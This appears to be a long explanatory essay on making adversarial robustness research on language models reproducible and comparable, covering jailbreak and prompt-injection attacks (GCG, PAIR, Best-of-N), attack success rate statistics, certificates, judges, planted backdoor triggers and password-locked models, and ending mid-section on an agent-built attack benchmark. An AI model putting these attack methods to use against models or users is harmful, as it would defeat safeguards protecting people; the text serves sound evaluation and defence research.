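# Making adversarial robustness research on language models reproducible, comparable and measurable

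## What a robustness result claims, and why language models make it harder to check

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended when someone crafts inputs to break it. The field grew around image classifiers after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Much of the attention has since moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A successful attack on one of these models can make it explain how to build a weapon or send a user's private files to a stranger.

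Suppose a researcher wants to test a chat model whose developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. She writes 100 such requests, and the model refuses them all. Each unaltered request is a *base prompt*, and getting it answered is one attack goal. She then runs an *attack*, a procedure that rewrites the base prompts to try to get the model to answer. A *judge* (a person, a rule or another model) classifies each response as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge counts 40 of the 100 responses as successes, so the *attack success rate*, or ASR, is 40%. She adds a *defence*, such as a filter that screens incoming text, and runs the same attack again. The ASR drops to 5%, and she reports that the defence works.

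Her attack looks for *jailbreaks*, inputs a user can give a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against the user's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives leaked data and deleted files as typical damage. Testing either kind of attack requires a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend. The attacker may have *white-box* access (the model's weights and gradients), *black-box* access (only its outputs), or something in between.

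Four families of attack recur in this literature.

- **GCG** (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. With white-box access, it appends a string of tokens (word fragments) to the request and uses gradients to pick replacements that make a compliant opening more probable.
- **PAIR**, from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, has a second language model write a prompt, read the target's reply and try again. It needs only black-box access and often fewer than twenty queries, against roughly 256,000 for GCG.
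- **Best-of-N** resends one request with small random changes, such as odd capitalisation, until a response passes. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, reached 89% on GPT-4o with 10,000 samples per request and a human check of the flagged responses, though a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.
- **Human attackers** proceed by trial and error. In an online competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attack strings succeeded in none.

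### Reproducible, comparable, valid

Whether the drop from 40% to 5% means anything to other people depends on three properties, none of which guarantees the others. A result is *reproducible* if others can repeat it from what the researcher published. It is *comparable* with another result if both measure the same quantity. It is *valid* if it measures what the researcher says it measures.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a result that is repeatable but wrong. One of the eight attacks it tested translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and translated the answers back. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%. A second judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each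 answer was, gave 2.7%. Anyone who reruns the phrase search on the same saved responses will get 96.0% again. But when the researchers read one selected response per request from the model Vicuna, 31 of the 50 had only translated the request back into English. The study did not check the second judge against human labels, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true figure either, though it is presumably much closer.

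The same experiments show that two figures can each be correct for their own set-up and still not be comparable. On Vicuna, under the stricter judge, an attack that keeps rewording the request beat DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, by 32 percentage points. The rewording attack could succeed on any of up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception had only one. When each had at most five, DeepInception led by 50 points. The change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. A larger sample would not fix this kind of mismatch, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

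A correct result can also be impossible to repeat. Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find adversarial suffixes that also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in up to 84% of cases. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some proprietary models became resistant to these attacks soon afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the providers fixed the weakness or just blocked the known strings.

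Published attack results can be reproduced fairly closely when the models remain available. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers, and from the original code where it existed. Under each paper's own settings, the rebuilt attacks differed from the reported ASR by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. Only attacks that fell more than 10 points short were eligible for a round of repairs, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it is. Even if reproduced perfectly, the 30 results would not have been directly comparable, because the papers used different prompts, models and judges. The team therefore reran every attack with one prompt set and one judge.

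Such lapses are the norm in the wider field. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 that use language models in security research, and found that every one contained at least one of nine pitfalls that can undermine validity or reproducibility. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

### The worst case and its two bounds

What the researcher really wants to know is how the model behaves on the worst input that her threat model allows. Schwinn and colleagues write this as

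δ\*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x′) ), taken over all x′ in C(x)

where x is the original input, f the model, C(x) the set of altered inputs open to the attacker, and d a measure of how far two outputs differ. A robust model is one with a small δ\*. For jailbreaks the simplest d takes the value 1 if the altered prompt gets a harmful answer where the original got a refusal, and 0 otherwise. Then δ\* is 1 for a base prompt as soon as a single allowed wording works, however hard that wording is to find. (Language models sample their answers at random, so strictly one should compare distributions of responses. The logic of the bounds is the same.)

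In most practical settings this maximum is NP-hard to compute, so no known method finds it efficiently, and researchers bound it from below and above instead. An attack tries some of the inputs in C(x) and reports the worst outcome it found. The true worst case is at least that bad, so the attack gives a lower bound on δ\*. A certificate is a proof that no input in C(x) can change the output by more than a stated amount, which gives an upper bound. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 base prompts and a certificate protects 10 of the others, the worst-case ASR is between 40% and 90%. In papers that report robustness instead of damage, the attack gives the upper bound and the certificate gives the lower bound.

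For a single base prompt, a successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, provided the judge is right. A failed attack gives only a trivial lower bound of zero on that vulnerability, so another attack might still succeed. The 5% in the imagined experiment therefore means that this attack, run in this way, broke five of the 100 prompts, and we don't know whether the other 95 can be broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one way round a defence is enough to refute it, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

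A failed attack can be weak evidence that a defence works. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, using a strengthened version of GCG on 50 base prompts. After 100 search steps, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.0%, and after 500 it was 99.3%. The 100-step ASR fell to 8.0% when the search left out the filter, and to 9.3% when the text was split into tokens differently during the search and the test, which a stray space can cause. The model and filter being tested were the same throughout, so a researcher who made either mistake would have reported that the defence stops about nine attacks in ten.

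Certificates do not have this problem, but on language models they cover very little. Chen and colleagues consider a safety detector that scores many copies of a prompt, each with every token masked at random with probability β, and averages the scores. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. The masks cover all of them with probability β^d, in which case the detector's input is the same as it would have been without the attack. The average score can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d. Take β = 0.9, a score of 0.98 on the original harmful prompt and an alarm threshold of 0.5. If the attacker replaces six tokens, the score is still at least 0.51, so the alarm is guaranteed. With seven, the lower bound drops to 0.46 and the alarm is no longer guaranteed. Even this limited guarantee requires the detector to recognise a harmful request with about nine in ten tokens hidden.

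Their measured certificates are about that size. With a related scheme that swaps tokens at random, a GPT-4o detector was certified against 2.02 replaced tokens on average. A Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41 when the attacker could alter only a suffix, but GCG suffixes are commonly 20 tokens long. These guarantees also cover only the detector, not the model's answer. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in the prompt and pools the responses, has a certificate against jailbreaks themselves. It assumes that an adversarial prompt always fails once a fixed number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds and that attack success declines gradually as more characters change.

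### What image research had, and how its defences fell anyway

This problem is especially well defined for image classifiers. Each picture has a correct label, so deciding whether an attack succeeded needs no interpretation. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount, typically 8/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to change what the picture shows. The attacker also has white-box access, because a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

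Researchers also had a dependable standard attack in AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four methods with fixed settings and takes the worst result for each picture. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used it to build a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations under fixed limits. They admitted only models that standard attacks can test fairly, which excluded defences that rely on randomness or block gradients. An early leader labelled 92.23% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 66.56% under the best known attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes the leaderboard as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

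Published defences still failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Such a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients to guide the search for damaging inputs, but those inputs still exist. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

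Better testing did not fix this. The share of defence papers that tried an *adaptive attack*, one designed or tuned against the particular defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, although almost all had been evaluated with adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques. Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

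Some image defences still hold up in tests, including adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked examples. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not generalise to other kinds of attack.

### What changes with language models

Schwinn and colleagues set the two fields side by side. Their comparison, slightly reworded:

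| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Clear, such as a wrong label | Robustness mixed up with the question of what the model ought to do |
| Limits on the attacker | Tractable, though incomplete | None |
| Automated attacks | Generally reliable | Currently weak |
| Datasets | Standardised | Several notions of harm mixed together |
| Access | Mostly white-box and open source | Often black-box and proprietary |
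| Evaluation frameworks | Standardised | Settings vary between studies |

The limits are missing because the attacker's goal is different. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that a bound made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker paints a dog over a cat, "dog" becomes the correct answer. A dangerous answer is dangerous whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything, and in some studies may even retrain the model. C(x) becomes the set of all texts, and researchers can no longer compare two attacks at equal strength, as they could with images.

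Language model research also lacks a useful check for faulty tests. In image research, an attacker without limits should always succeed, if only by swapping in another picture, so an unlimited attack that fails reveals a faulty test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, because text changes in discrete steps and gradients guide the search poorly. On Llama-2, with no defence beyond its own safety training, Chao and colleagues measured an ASR of 2% for GCG and 4% for PAIR, using the open safety classifier Llama Guard as judge. Such low figures could mean that the model is robust or that the attacks are weak, and the experiment alone cannot distinguish the two. Schwinn and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Andriushchenko and colleagues came close to 100% in 2024 by starting automated searches from prompts that people had designed.

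Checking a robustness result depends on access to the model and on the evaluation framework. Companies update proprietary models without notice, and a tester often cannot tell the model from the filters around it. Even with open-weight models, differences in chat formatting or numerical precision can make two runs of nominally the same attack give different results. Running the models is also expensive. Schwinn and colleagues therefore thought outside re-evaluations, which had exposed weaknesses in over 50 image defences, were unlikely to become common for language models. Within the year, Nasr and colleagues had broken 12 language-model defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%. But many of that team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so researchers elsewhere may still lack the resources for such work.

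The objective causes the most trouble because the rest of the experiment depends on it. Schwinn and colleagues propose that some studies replace "harmful" with simpler goals that a program can check. Rando and colleagues doubt that safety has a formal definition to optimise against, and describe the problems with using a language model as a judge instead. Many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the response is harmless. Some judges are themselves vulnerable to attack. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

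## State exactly what the attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attack goals that the attacker reached, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. The attacker may have had one try at each goal or several hundred. In the imagined experiment, the attack got answers to 40 of 100 base prompts, so the researcher would report an ASR of 40% however many responses she sampled per prompt. If she sampled one, the model is easy to attack, but if she sampled 500 and counted only the most harmful, the model may have refused almost every time.

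Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such numbers using two terms from statistics. An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study aims to measure, and an *estimate* is the value calculated from its data. They imagine a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The two percentages describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, which depends on who took part and how many. Calling the treatment better is a further judgement, because three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost. Researchers who measure 65% for a new jailbreak and 40% for an old one, and conclude that the new one is superior, make the same inference and judgement.

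### What fixes the estimand

For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three parts:

- The *success criteria* state which responses count as harmful for a given base prompt. They stand for an ideal verdict, such as that of an expert applying a written policy. The judge in the experiment only approximates it.
- The *goal distribution* is the population of harmful requests that the base prompts are supposed to represent.
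- The *conditions* cover the attacker's access, information and resources, including whether the attacker tuned the attack on the target itself or on another model.

A rule for aggregation completes the definition by turning several tries at one goal into a single success or failure. In the simplest case there is one try, and the estimand is

α = P[ s( L(τ(P)), P ) = 1 ], with P drawn from the goal distribution

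where τ is the attack's rewriting of base prompt P, L the target model's response and s the success criteria. The ASR is an estimate of α from a finite list of prompts and an imperfect judge.

They argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense if two conditions hold. *Conceptual coherence* requires that comparing the two estimands would support the claim. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR accurately estimates its own estimand. Validity fails when the base prompts aren't harmful or when the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

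ASRs may not be comparable even within one study. Some evaluations report a separate ASR for each category of harm and conclude that a model is more vulnerable in one category than in another. But nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts across categories, so the hate speech prompts, for example, may be harder for the model to handle safely than the adult content prompts. The comparison would be sound if each set of prompts were a sample of what real users ask in that category, because a higher ASR would then mean that the deployed model misbehaves more often on such requests.

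### One try against 392

Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who proposed Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the prompt alone and varies the *decoding settings*, which control how the model picks each next token. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang's team reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

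For each base prompt, Generation Exploitation used 49 decoding settings and sampled eight responses under each, which makes 392 responses. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one, and the judge ruled on that. GCG ran for 500 search steps on each prompt, after which the team sampled one response to the final version. So 0.31 is a *one-shot* rate, and 0.89 is in effect a *Top-K* rate with K = 392: the share of prompts for which at least one of K responses succeeds. (Chouldechova and colleagues write "Top-1 of K" for the same thing.)

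A little probability shows how much the extra tries are worth. Suppose each response to a certain prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt has probability p = 0.01 of succeeding on each of K = 392 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A model that refuses such a prompt 99 times in 100 will therefore almost always count as broken. Even a prompt that works once in a thousand tries has a 32% chance of counting as a success.

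The two published figures therefore can't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 tries, taken from the 500 versions of the prompt that its search passes through.

They also reran Generation Exploitation to find out where its high score came from, sampling 49 responses to each of the same 100 base prompts under every decoding setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest *temperatures*. Temperature controls how far sampling strays from the model's most probable tokens. The Top-49 ASR climbed steadily with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed as the temperature rose, but others moved from practically zero to slightly above it, which is enough when there are 49 tries. The gain therefore came mostly from combining varied responses with many tries, and much less from any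 setting that weakens the model on a single try. This explanation holds less well for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-shot ASR also rose with temperature.

### Why a one-shot rate does not determine a Top-K rate

Putting a published one-shot ASR into the formula as p gives the wrong risk at 100 tries, because p differs from prompt to prompt. For example, two models might each have a one-shot ASR of 10%. On the first, every base prompt succeeds one time in ten. On the second, a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 tries per prompt, the first model has an expected ASR of 99.5%, while the second is still at 10%.

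Real models fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections succeeded against the Anthropic model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Presumably some of the test cases were much harder than others. Assuming independence would therefore have greatly overstated the risk from 100 attempts, though the 4.7% alone would have greatly understated it. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how prompt-injection success grows with repeated attempts, and OpenAI's gave a single score.

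The spread of p across prompts can also reverse a ranking of attacks as the number of tries grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 base prompts. One used the random text changes of Best-of-N, and the other, ADV-LLM, used a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM did better on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had reached 92.6% of the goals, against 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

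Which model ranks as more robust can also depend on how many responses the attacker gets per prompt. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) attacked Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B with REINFORCE-GCG, a variant of GCG. With one response per prompt, both models had an attack success rate of 37%. With 50 responses, the rate was 84% for Gemma and 68% for Llama. Under plain GCG, Gemma looked slightly safer with one response (25% against 32%) and slightly less safe with 50 (73% against 65%), although gaps that small on 100 prompts could be partly due to chance.

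More responses also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, which can inflate the attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 responses that the judge had marked as harmful, and many were false alarms. After a correction for these errors, repeated sampling still raised GCG's success rate on Gemma from 20% to 70%.

Sampling 1,000 responses per prompt is expensive, and Feng and colleagues offer a way to predict the result from fewer. They assume that the success probabilities of the individual prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. (This α is a different quantity from the estimand above.) They estimate both from the number of successes per prompt. For large N, the share of goals still unreached then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which gives

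ASR at N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n tries) × (n/N)^α

If an attack has reached 60% of the goals after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the unreached 40% should halve by the thousandth try, giving an ASR of about 80%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions from 100 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average from the true ASR at 1,000 tries. Putting each prompt's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N gave predictions that were off by 12.04 points. That method tends to underestimate the ASR because it treats a prompt that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed.

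The fitted α changes with the attack, model, judge and set of prompts. The Beta curve also assumes that every prompt can eventually succeed, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as N grows, even if the real ASR would not. It seems safest to trust the prediction only over the range that Feng and colleagues tested.

### When every try has to work

Top-K success suits an attacker who needs one harmful answer and can keep asking. An attacker who wants to share a jailbreak with others needs a prompt that works reliably, so the relevant probability is p^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. If p is 0.5, a prompt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times.

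Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a metric of this strict kind in *The Great Pretender*. When they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR dropping from 96% to 80%. However, they used only ten base prompts, and the decline vanished when they set the judge's temperature to zero. The decline therefore came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts and is weak evidence about whether the attacks work reliably. The low repeat rate of successful Best-of-N prompts is better evidence on that question.

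Papers call all of these quantities "ASR", and the more specific labels are not much help. In one large comparison of jailbreaks, "Top-1" means that at least one version of an attack worked on a given prompt. The paper on the GPTFuzzer jailbreak uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single template that worked on the most prompts. The main variants, adapted from a longer list by Chouldechova and colleagues, are these:

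| Rate | What counts as success | What raises or lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | The single sampled response is harmful | Does not grow with the number of tries |
| Top-K | At least one of K responses is harmful | Rises with K |
| All-of-k | Every one of k responses or verdicts is harmful | Falls with k |
| Best template, new prompts | The template that did best on other prompts works on this one | Usually rises with the number of templates to choose from |
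| Best template, same prompts | The template that did best on these very prompts works on this one | Rises with the number of templates, and flatters the winner because the same prompts chose it |

### The resampling baseline

If more tries alone can raise an ASR, a jailbreak that uses many tries should at least beat the unaltered prompts given the same number. Published comparisons often don't give the baseline as many tries. In the large comparison just mentioned, Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per prompt, but their baseline sent each unaltered prompt only once.

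Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, sampling 50 responses per prompt at temperature 2.0. The unaltered prompts reached an ASR of 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 0.88 ± 0.04 and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not directly comparable, although Chouldechova's team expects the judges to agree on most responses.

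The results call for caution for two more reasons. Chu and colleagues' base prompts had an ASR of 0.31 on this model with a single try, partly because many of them ask for nothing harmful. Temperature 2.0 is also extreme. When Beyer and colleagues resampled unaltered prompts on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked near temperature 1.0 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent. Some of the 0.83 could therefore come from the judge mistaking garbled text for harmful answers, though the two teams used different models and judges.

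The baseline is strong at ordinary temperatures as well. At temperature 1.0, Beyer and colleagues' unaltered prompts went from 12% with one response to 71% with 1,000. On a Llama 3 model protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence built into the model's weights, they went only from 1% to 13%. Resampling is thus hard to beat on some models and weak on others, which is a good reason to measure it each time. Chouldechova and colleagues ask that any new jailbreak with a Top-K score show that it clearly outperforms resampling, and they suggest Best-of-N as a tougher comparison. (Equal numbers of tries can still differ greatly in cost.)

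### Greedy decoding and the distribution of responses

Many attack papers use *greedy decoding* instead of random sampling. The model outputs the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same response apart from small numerical differences, which makes an experiment easier to repeat. But deployed chatbots usually sample, and greedy decoding produces only one of the many responses their users might get. If a model starts its answer with a refusal 95% of the time and complies otherwise, greedy decoding will produce a refusal every time, but with sampling about one user in twenty will get the harmful answer.

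Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled 1,024 responses per request from three open-weight models and found that the average response was more toxic than the greedy one. Beyer and colleagues did not see this in their larger set of attacks, where greedy responses succeeded 16.4% of the time and single sampled responses 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So greedy decoding does not reliably make a model look safer than one random response would. It overstates safety mainly because any single response will usually miss harmful answers that appear once in fifty or a hundred tries.

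Scholten and colleagues propose to estimate how often such answers occur and to put a bound on the result. The tester samples n responses to a prompt, counts the harmful ones and computes an upper confidence limit on p, the probability that the next response is harmful. When none of the n responses is harmful, the 95% limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 1,024, this upper limit on p is about 0.29%. For n = 1 it is 95%, so one refusal rules out almost nothing. Even if p were 0.29%, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

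They applied the same bound to a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampled answers still contained it. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%, though the true probabilities may be lower.

A full set of responses also shows how an attack works. Beyer and colleagues scored each response for harmfulness between 0 and 1 and found that the scores tend to cluster into refusals, compliant answers of little use, and harmful answers. As GCG's search went on, refusals became rarer, but on most models the remaining answers did not become more harmful. A rising ASR alone would not show whether an attack reduced refusals or made the answers more harmful.

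All of this concerns the responses to a fixed prompt. As Scholten and colleagues acknowledge, it does not cover other wordings, so even a very tight bound for one prompt does not bound the worst case.

### What to report

Some red teaming doesn't need an attack success rate. A tester who gets a model to produce usable weapon instructions has shown that the model can do so, and the developer can act on that one example. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their argument because its purpose is to find unknown problems and nobody has to compare the result with anything. Their argument applies once the tester claims that one model is safer than another, or that a patch has halved the problem.

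For those claims, readers need to know how the researcher arrived at the number. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the published code. Nobody can repair this later unless the researchers kept the individual responses and verdicts. A sentence of this form covers the essentials:

> [Attack], with [access] and tuned on [prompts and model], reached [x] of [n] goals from [source of prompts] on [model, version and decoding settings]. Success means that [the single response / at least one of K responses / all K responses] met [criterion] according to [judge]. The unaltered prompts, with the same number of responses and the same rule, reached [y].

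For the imagined experiment, the statement might read: "With black-box access to the March version of the model at temperature 1.0, the rewriting attack succeeded on 40 of 100 goals from our list of fraud and weapons requests. We tuned the attack on the same model with 50 other prompts. We counted a goal as a success if two human raters judged that at least one of 20 responses gave instructions specific enough to follow. The unaltered prompts succeeded on 31 goals, with the same number of responses and the same rule."

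## Choose a goal whose success can be checked

When researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the success criterion is the hardest detail to define precisely. In the imagined experiment, two people decided whether a response gave instructions specific enough to follow, and two other people might have decided differently. Schwinn and colleagues argue that many studies should avoid this problem by choosing a simpler goal that a program can check.

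### What "harmful output" mixes together

They object to "harmful output" as a goal because it mixes the question of what a model should refuse with the question of how easily an attacker can change its behaviour. They give the example of copyright. Some robustness benchmarks count reproducing protected text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, and those models may reproduce a passage whenever a user asks. Suppose a fifth of the base prompts ask for such text, and two models resist attacks equally well on the rest. The model that copies freely could score up to 20 percentage points worse overall, even though no attack caused the difference.

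Schwinn and colleagues also think that each of the usual experiment's many parts, from the prompts to the judge, adds unknown biases. For instance, a new version of a proprietary judge can change the result drastically.

Another weak point is the proxy for harm that the attack optimises. GCG and its many descendants try to make the model start its response agreeably, in the hope that a harmful answer will follow. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG 800 times against four open-weight models and labelled the responses by hand. Attacks that came closer to forcing the agreeable opening met fewer outright refusals, but the failure rate stayed above 80% because the models agreed to help and then gave incomplete, off-topic or sarcastic answers. Failures remained common even when the team wrote the opening into the model's response themselves.

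Other work supports this. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) reports that attacks on Vicuna-13B usually failed if they scored badly at forcing the target text, but a good score did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated how harmful responses were at different stages of several attack searches, and the ratings stayed roughly the same as the searches went on.

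### Narrower harms and simpler checks

One remedy is to study a single narrow harm at a time. Schwinn and colleagues suggest explicit instructions to use slurs, because a program can detect slurs with little more than a word list. The check will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a response quotes a slur to condemn it. But everyone who applies the same list to the same responses will get the same count, whatever their cultural background. Researchers would also spend less time reading disturbing material. Benchmarks for other harms could follow one by one, each with its own score.

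A less drastic option is to keep harmful output as the goal and drop the requests that are hardest to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tried this with 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. It kept the 41 on which four automated judges agreed best with people, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70% (one caption gives the starting figure as 53%). The selection seems to have used the same labels as the accuracy measurement, which inflates the result. Even so, the judges were wrong about three responses in ten.

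*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes another way to get checkable answers, which is to make models refuse harmless questions that have known solutions. A simple instruction to refuse mathematics made Llama 3.1 70B refuse over 99% of maths questions. A program can then compare the answers a jailbreak extracts with the answer key, so the test measures both whether the model complied and whether its answer was correct. In a variant, a language model reworded the problems to include harmful-sounding terms without changing the answers. This triggers the target's existing safety training.

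### Token forcing and hidden keys

A *proxy objective* is a simpler goal with an automatic check, which the researcher uses in place of "elicit harmful content". The most common one is to make the model produce an exact sequence of tokens. The attacker looks for a suffix x that minimises the *token-forcing loss*

L(x) = −Σ log p( tᵢ | c(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ ), summed over i = 1, …, T

where t₁ to t_T are the target tokens and c(x) is everything the model reads, including the suffix. For each target token, one takes the probability that the model gives it after that input and the target tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities with the sign reversed, so a lower loss means a more probable target. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05, and the model will produce the whole sequence 35% of the time when it samples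 at temperature 1. At 0.5 per token, the loss is about 6.9 and the sequence appears about once in a thousand tries.

GCG already minimises this loss, with the agreeable opening as its target. The problem Zhu and colleagues found comes from treating that opening as a sign of harm. If the target sequence is itself the goal, the loss measures exactly what the researcher wants to know, and she can track it at every step of the search without a judge.

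Schwinn and colleagues' other example is a model trained to withhold something, such as a key, until it receives a hidden trigger. The researcher knows that some input releases the key, so if an attack doesn't find one, the fault lies with the attack. In image research, researchers could check the test itself in this way by using an attacker without limits, but language model research has mostly lacked such a check. Academics may struggle to imitate the defences of commercial models, which they can't inspect, so Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies supply the models with hidden keys.

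*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on much the same idea. The organisers trained five Llama-2 models to answer safely unless the request ended in a secret string, which was different for each model. Contestants searched for the strings, and another model scored how unsafe the answers became. Among 12 valid submissions, one contained an exact copy of a planted string. No entry worked as well as the planted string on four of the five models, but on the fifth, one team found a string that worked better and shared no tokens with it.

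The contest also shows a weakness of planted triggers. The two best teams compared the five models to look for tokens whose internal representations the planting had changed most, but real attackers are unlikely to have a set of near-identical models to compare. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) raises a related concern about models that hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. The outcome of an attack on such a model depends on how well the developer locked it as well as on how strong the attack is, so a key-hiding benchmark would need several models locked in different ways.

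### Does skill at a proxy task carry over?

Proxy objectives are useful only if an algorithm that does well on them also does well on attacks people care about. *Claudini* (2026) provides a test of this. It gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack methods with their scores and a script for evaluating new ones. The agent wrote an attack algorithm, ran it, read the result and tried again, about 100 times.

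Each attack had to make the model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using a 15-token suffix and no other input, within a fixed budget of 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A random target has no meaning to exploit, so the score should depend only on how well the algorithm searches. For the same reason, the team removed parts of the older methods that only help with jailbreaks, such as feedback from a judge.

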